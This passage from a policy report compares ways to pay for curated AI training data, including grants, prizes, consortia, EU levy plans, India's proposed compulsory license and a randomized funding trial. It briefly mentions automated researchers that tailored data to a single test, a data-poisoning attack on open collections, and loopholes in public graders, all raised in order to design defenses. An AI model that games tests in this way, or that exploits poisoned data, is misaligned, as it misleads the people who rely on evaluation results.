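|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | Taxpayers or charities | Applicants propose, reviewers select | Usually anyone | Expert review, mostly before the work |
| Government purchase | Taxpayers | A public agency | Anyone, or approved users | Random samples before payment |
| Prize | A sponsor, only for success | Contestants | Anyone, if the rules require release | Training tests with secret questions |
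| Consortium | Member developers | Members | Members | Audits of what members supply |
| Levy | Companies selling AI | The fund or its recipients | Depends on the fund's rules | Left open in the European plans |
| Mandatory license | Developers with revenue | Developers, from existing works | Developers that follow the license | Developers do their own filtering |
| Research condition | Research funders | Researchers | Anyone | Archive staff or journals |

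### Grants, purchases and prizes

Grants suit work that nobody yet knows how to do well, such as writing tests for new kinds of deception. But applicants may propose work that will earn them a publication instead of work that addresses what models get wrong. A funder can reduce this problem by publishing a list of measured failures and inviting proposals to fix them. It can also reserve money for corrections, which researchers have less reason to propose.

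Government purchasing works better when the agency can specify the product, such as 5,000 checked medical questions in Tamil. Like a private buyer, the agency risks receiving a delivery padded with filler, so it should hold back part of the payment until its own experts have inspected a random sample.

*Unlocking AI for All* (Frazier, 2024) proposes public data banks that would give startups and researchers data they can't otherwise get. Frazier suggests that an independent authority might be a safer host than the government, which could find unexpected uses for sensitive data. He leaves open when a startup becomes too big to qualify, whether the bank should take a share of users' later income, and whether users must publish their findings.

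Restricting access in this way could help competition but do little for reliability. If the excluded companies handled nine out of ten chatbot conversations, the bank's data could directly improve at most the remaining tenth. But Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody Stands to Benefit from Clearer "Data Rules"* warns that open data can favor companies with the most computing power. Charging large companies for access would address both concerns better than excluding them, though the bank would have to stop the data from leaking.

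Governments have so far done more to share data they already hold than to fund new curation. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) describes a handbook that India's technology ministry launched on October 31. Such a framework may reduce the underuse of existing data, but it doesn't pay anyone to check new answers.

A prize would pay for results. A sponsor might offer $10 million for the dataset that most reduces a set of models' errors about drugs. It would train the same models on each entry and compare them on secret questions. If 20 equally capable teams entered, each would win $500,000 on average, so a sensible team would spend no more than that on its entry. Small teams might need money in advance.

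Contestants for a prize could tailor their data to one test without improving models more generally, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did. To discourage this, a sponsor could use several tests, keep them all secret, and score each entry only once. The European and Indian plans rely on levies and licenses rather than prizes.

### Developers sharing the bill

A consortium can fund shared curation without tax money. In the eight-firm example, an equal fee was enough to reach the joint optimum, as long as members could exclude anyone who didn't pay. Tying each member's accuracy to its contribution would also discourage free-riding.

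Developers are unlikely to pool data that gives them a lead. They have more reason to share tests and examples of dangerous failures, because a scandal at one company can lead to regulation of them all. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Social media companies have long pooled digital fingerprints of terrorist images through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. In both cases rivals cooperate on safety, but neither arrangement is a joint purchase of training data.

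A data consortium could also become a cartel. The largest developers could agree to hold down physicians' wages, and they could set a high entry fee to keep smaller companies out. Fees based on revenue would make it easier for small companies to join. An independent manager could hire the experts without letting members coordinate on pay, but competition authorities would still have to watch what else the members discussed.

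### Trading questions instead of money

Forums such as Stack Overflow have people who can answer questions that chatbots can't. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) propose an exchange without payment. A chatbot company collects questions its model handles badly and sends a few to a forum, which publishes the ones that suit its members. The company can learn from the answers, and the forum gains visitors and challenging questions.

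They rule out payment because volunteers may lose interest if they see someone else making money from their unpaid answers, and because a forum that depends on an AI company may begin to serve the company instead of its members.

The company and the forum often prefer different questions. Suppose the forum has room for one of three questions. The first is worth 9 to the company and 1 to the forum, the second is worth 1 to the company and 9 to the forum, and the third is worth 5 to each. Fono and colleagues define the ideal choice as the one with the highest product of the two values. The products are 9, 9 and 25, so the third question is the ideal choice.

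Finding this ideal would require both sides to reveal information they would rather keep private. In the proposed exchange, the company instead learns from experience which questions the forum accepts. In simulations with real Stack Exchange questions, the company got 51 to 63 percent of its estimated ideal benefit and the forum 58 to 70 percent. These figures may be slightly low, because the method tends to overestimate the ideal.

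But Fono and colleagues only simulated the exchange, without posting the questions or training a model on new answers. They measured a question's value to the company by how hard its first 64 tokens were for a small model to predict, and its value to the forum by page views. A badly written question can be hard to predict without teaching a model anything. The simulations show that a bargain between the company and the forum is possible, but not that it would make a model more reliable.

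Volunteers in this exchange also work for free for a company that sells the result. The forum can reject batches of questions that seem to serve only the company, but this protects the forum more than the volunteers. If the company were required to release any corrections it makes to the answers, volunteers would get something back.

### European proposals for a levy

In 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, called for a levy on the revenue of every company that sells or operates AI models commercially in Europe. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, developers would get protection from lawsuits over training on material accessible online.

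On November 10, Open Future, a European policy group that consulted Mistral, released a more detailed plan, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026). It would charge companies a percentage of what they earn in the EU by selling access to models. EU law currently lets developers mine publicly available works unless the owners object. Under the plan, owners could no longer object separately, but they could keep work out by putting it behind a paywall. Research and open-source releases would be exempt until someone sold access to the model.

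Creators and other rights holders would receive most of the fund, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future hasn't set the rate or the shares.

Under a levy on revenue, unlike a price per item, a developer pays nothing extra to train on one more article, so it has no reason to leave out useful text. A levy also makes free-riders contribute, because they can't avoid it by waiting for a rival to pay.

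However, most of the levy might not pay for checking data. Suppose a 2 percent levy on €10 billion in revenue raises €200 million, and 30 percent of that, or €60 million, goes to libraries and similar institutions. If they spend a fifth of their share on checked data, that is €12 million, or 6 percent of the levy. The rest might support good writing and preserve old books, which are different goals from checking data.

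The levy's supporters disagree about what it is for. Before the detailed plan appeared, Paul Keller of Open Future proposed a broad fund for the information ecosystem in a white paper. Keller (2025) presents that proposal in *Beyond AI and copyright* as an alternative to focusing on individual creators' rights. In his essay for Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* series, he argues that part of the revenue should go to public AI, including datasets. Creative Commons supports a levy without an individual right to payment in *Key Issues* (2026). But the European Parliament has rejected a flat-rate global license and wants creators to be able to exclude their work.

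A fund could commission missing data only if it had discretion over its spending, rather than having to divide all its money among existing works. A discretionary fund is better for curation, though many creators would understandably prefer to be paid for their own work. Another option is to reserve a fixed percentage for new, checked material and divide the rest among creators.

Opponents worry about losing AI development. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, which Meta funded, argues that any rule on training data favors developers or owners at the other's expense. Castro (2026), in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, warns that restrictions on public data will push developers to more permissive countries. Open Future's plan would partly avoid this problem because it loosens restrictions and charges for sales in Europe wherever the models were trained.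 A company could still raise its European prices or delay its products there.

No levy was in force in early December 2026. The European Commission had set a November 3 deadline for its consultation on copyright and AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Two weeks later, Germany and ten other countries asked for legislation (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). On December 3, Teraz.sk reported that 13 countries wanted the Commission to consider giving creators a legal right to payment (*Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov*, 2026).

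Germany seems to want a narrower charge. Its November 27 paper would base payment on AI output that competes directly with human work, according to *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026). The German paper doesn't settle what counts as direct competition. A developer that used a checked dataset only to prevent mistakes might owe nothing for it.

### India's mandatory license

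In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory license that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully. Owners couldn't refuse. Once a developer sold its AI product, it would owe a share of its revenue to a new body called the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Owners would have to register their works to receive royalties. Digital Watch's *India moves toward mandatory AI royalty regime* adds that government experts would set the rates, which would be reviewed periodically and could be challenged in court, and that developers would have to file summaries of their training data.

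The committee's reasoning resembles the economic argument for a subsidy. The committee said free use could cause "long-term underproduction of human-generated content," according to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*. But a royalty, like a fixed license fee, gives a publisher no extra reason to check its facts unless the royalty formula depends on quality.

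The money may also fail to reach content owners. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) cites an Indian labor welfare fund that collected 52 billion rupees (about $600 million) without distributing it. It also objects that CRCAT would be the only body able to license Indian content for training, so owners couldn't switch to a competitor that paid them more. But a single collector saves small developers from negotiating with thousands of owners. Strict payout deadlines and public accounts would address the failure to distribute money, and letting several collectors compete for owners would help with the lack of choice.

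Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) makes a different objection, that the scheme would pay only copyright owners. Public domain collections and many open projects would receive nothing, although someone has to maintain them.

The plan appears to have stalled. Nasscom, an industry association, dissented within the committee, preferring to let developers train freely unless owners opted out, as Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* explains. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it had not prepared one.

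In July, the Delhi High Court refused to issue a temporary order against OpenAI in a case brought by the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge provisionally found OpenAI's training lawful and said that needing licenses from many sources would make such models uneconomic. The objection about licenses is weaker against a single blanket license, which would spare developers from negotiating with each source. But if courts let developers train for free, the government will find it harder to persuade them to accept a fee.

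### Conditions on research money

Funders can also require the researchers they already support to share their data. The experiments would happen anyway, so the main added cost is documenting, checking and storing the results. Creative Commons wants the EU to require publicly funded researchers to put their publications in open repositories without delay. It also wants the law to let researchers share the datasets they use for text and data mining, so that others can reproduce their work.

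Researchers who are required to share their data may comply by uploading a badly labeled file that nobody can use. The Protein Data Bank pays curators to prevent this. A funder could also pay for the time needed to prepare the data and withhold the last 5 percent of the grant until an outside reader has used it. This is probably the cheapest design for scientific facts, but it won't produce practice tasks or honesty tests unless researchers were already planning to make them.

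### Problems that money doesn't solve

If a funder publishes its test answers, developers may train on them by accident or on purpose. The funder could, for example, publish 8,000 of 10,000 questions for training and keep 2,000 secret for testing. The two groups need to cover different cases, because a model could otherwise pass by reproducing the answer to a slightly reworded training question. The funder would also have to replace the secret questions as developers learned what was in them.

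Open projects can attract tampering. A volunteer collection may accept far more documents from strangers than Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. Anyone can also take their time looking for loopholes in a published grader. Openness helps people find mistakes, as it did with the fabricated protein structures, but this is useful only if someone is responsible for correcting them. A public dataset needs a record of who changed each item, and developers should be able to return to an earlier version.

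Grants are slow. If a funder takes six months to invite and judge proposals and the work takes another year, the data arrives 18 months after someone identified the need. By then, models may have mastered the tasks the data was meant to teach. A standing team with an annual budget could choose new topics every month. Slow grants still make sense for data that stays useful, such as laboratory measurements.

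Public money also lets officials influence what models are trained to present as true. A health ministry might remove criticism of its own policies from a medical dataset and call the removal quality control. An independent board and several funders with different interests would help prevent this. Public funding is safest for topics where experts can point to measurements or documents. On disputed questions, curators could record each view and the evidence for it instead of selecting an official answer.

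### A trial with randomly chosen topics

Before spending $100 million, a funder could test whether paying for curation leads to fewer model mistakes. Suppose experts nominate 200 narrow topics on which current models often make mistakes, such as drug interactions during pregnancy or tenants' rights in a particular state. The organizers pair topics with similar error rates and toss a coin to choose which topic in each pair gets funding. Before the coin tosses, a separate team writes secret test questions for all 200 topics.

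The funder then releases checked training data on the 100 chosen topics, and the organizers test new models a year or two later. If errors fall from 20 to 12 percent on funded topics and from 20 to 15 percent on the others, the estimated effect is

(20 − 12) − (20 − 15) = 3 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all eight points to the data. If differences between paired topics have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 100 pairs would have a standard error of 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point. The trial would then probably detect a three-point effect but could easily miss a one-point effect.

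Shah and colleagues paid about $30 for a clinician's rubric. At that price per item, 2,000 training items on each of 100 topics would cost $6 million, and 200 test questions on each of the 200 topics would add $1.2 million.

The organizers should check each step as well as the final result. Vendors could report confidentially how much private data developers bought on each topic, which would show whether public money had replaced private spending. An independent team could also train an open model with and without the new data. If the data improved the open model but commercial models didn't improve, their developers probably either ignored the data or already had something similar. If the open model didn't improve either, the data might be the problem.

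The data would look less useful than it was if training on one drug improved answers about another, or if developers moved their own spending to the unfunded topics. Choosing topics with little in common would reduce the first problem, and the vendors' reports would help reveal the second.

Honesty is harder to test by comparing funded and unfunded topics, because a model that learns to admit uncertainty about one topic may do so on all of them. The comparison would then miss the benefit. To measure general honesty, researchers would have to randomize training runs, giving honesty data to some copies of a model and the same amount of ordinary data to others. They could then compare the copies under pressure to lie, as MASK does. Only developers can run this experiment on the largest models, so a funder might offer them access to its secret tests if they publish the results.
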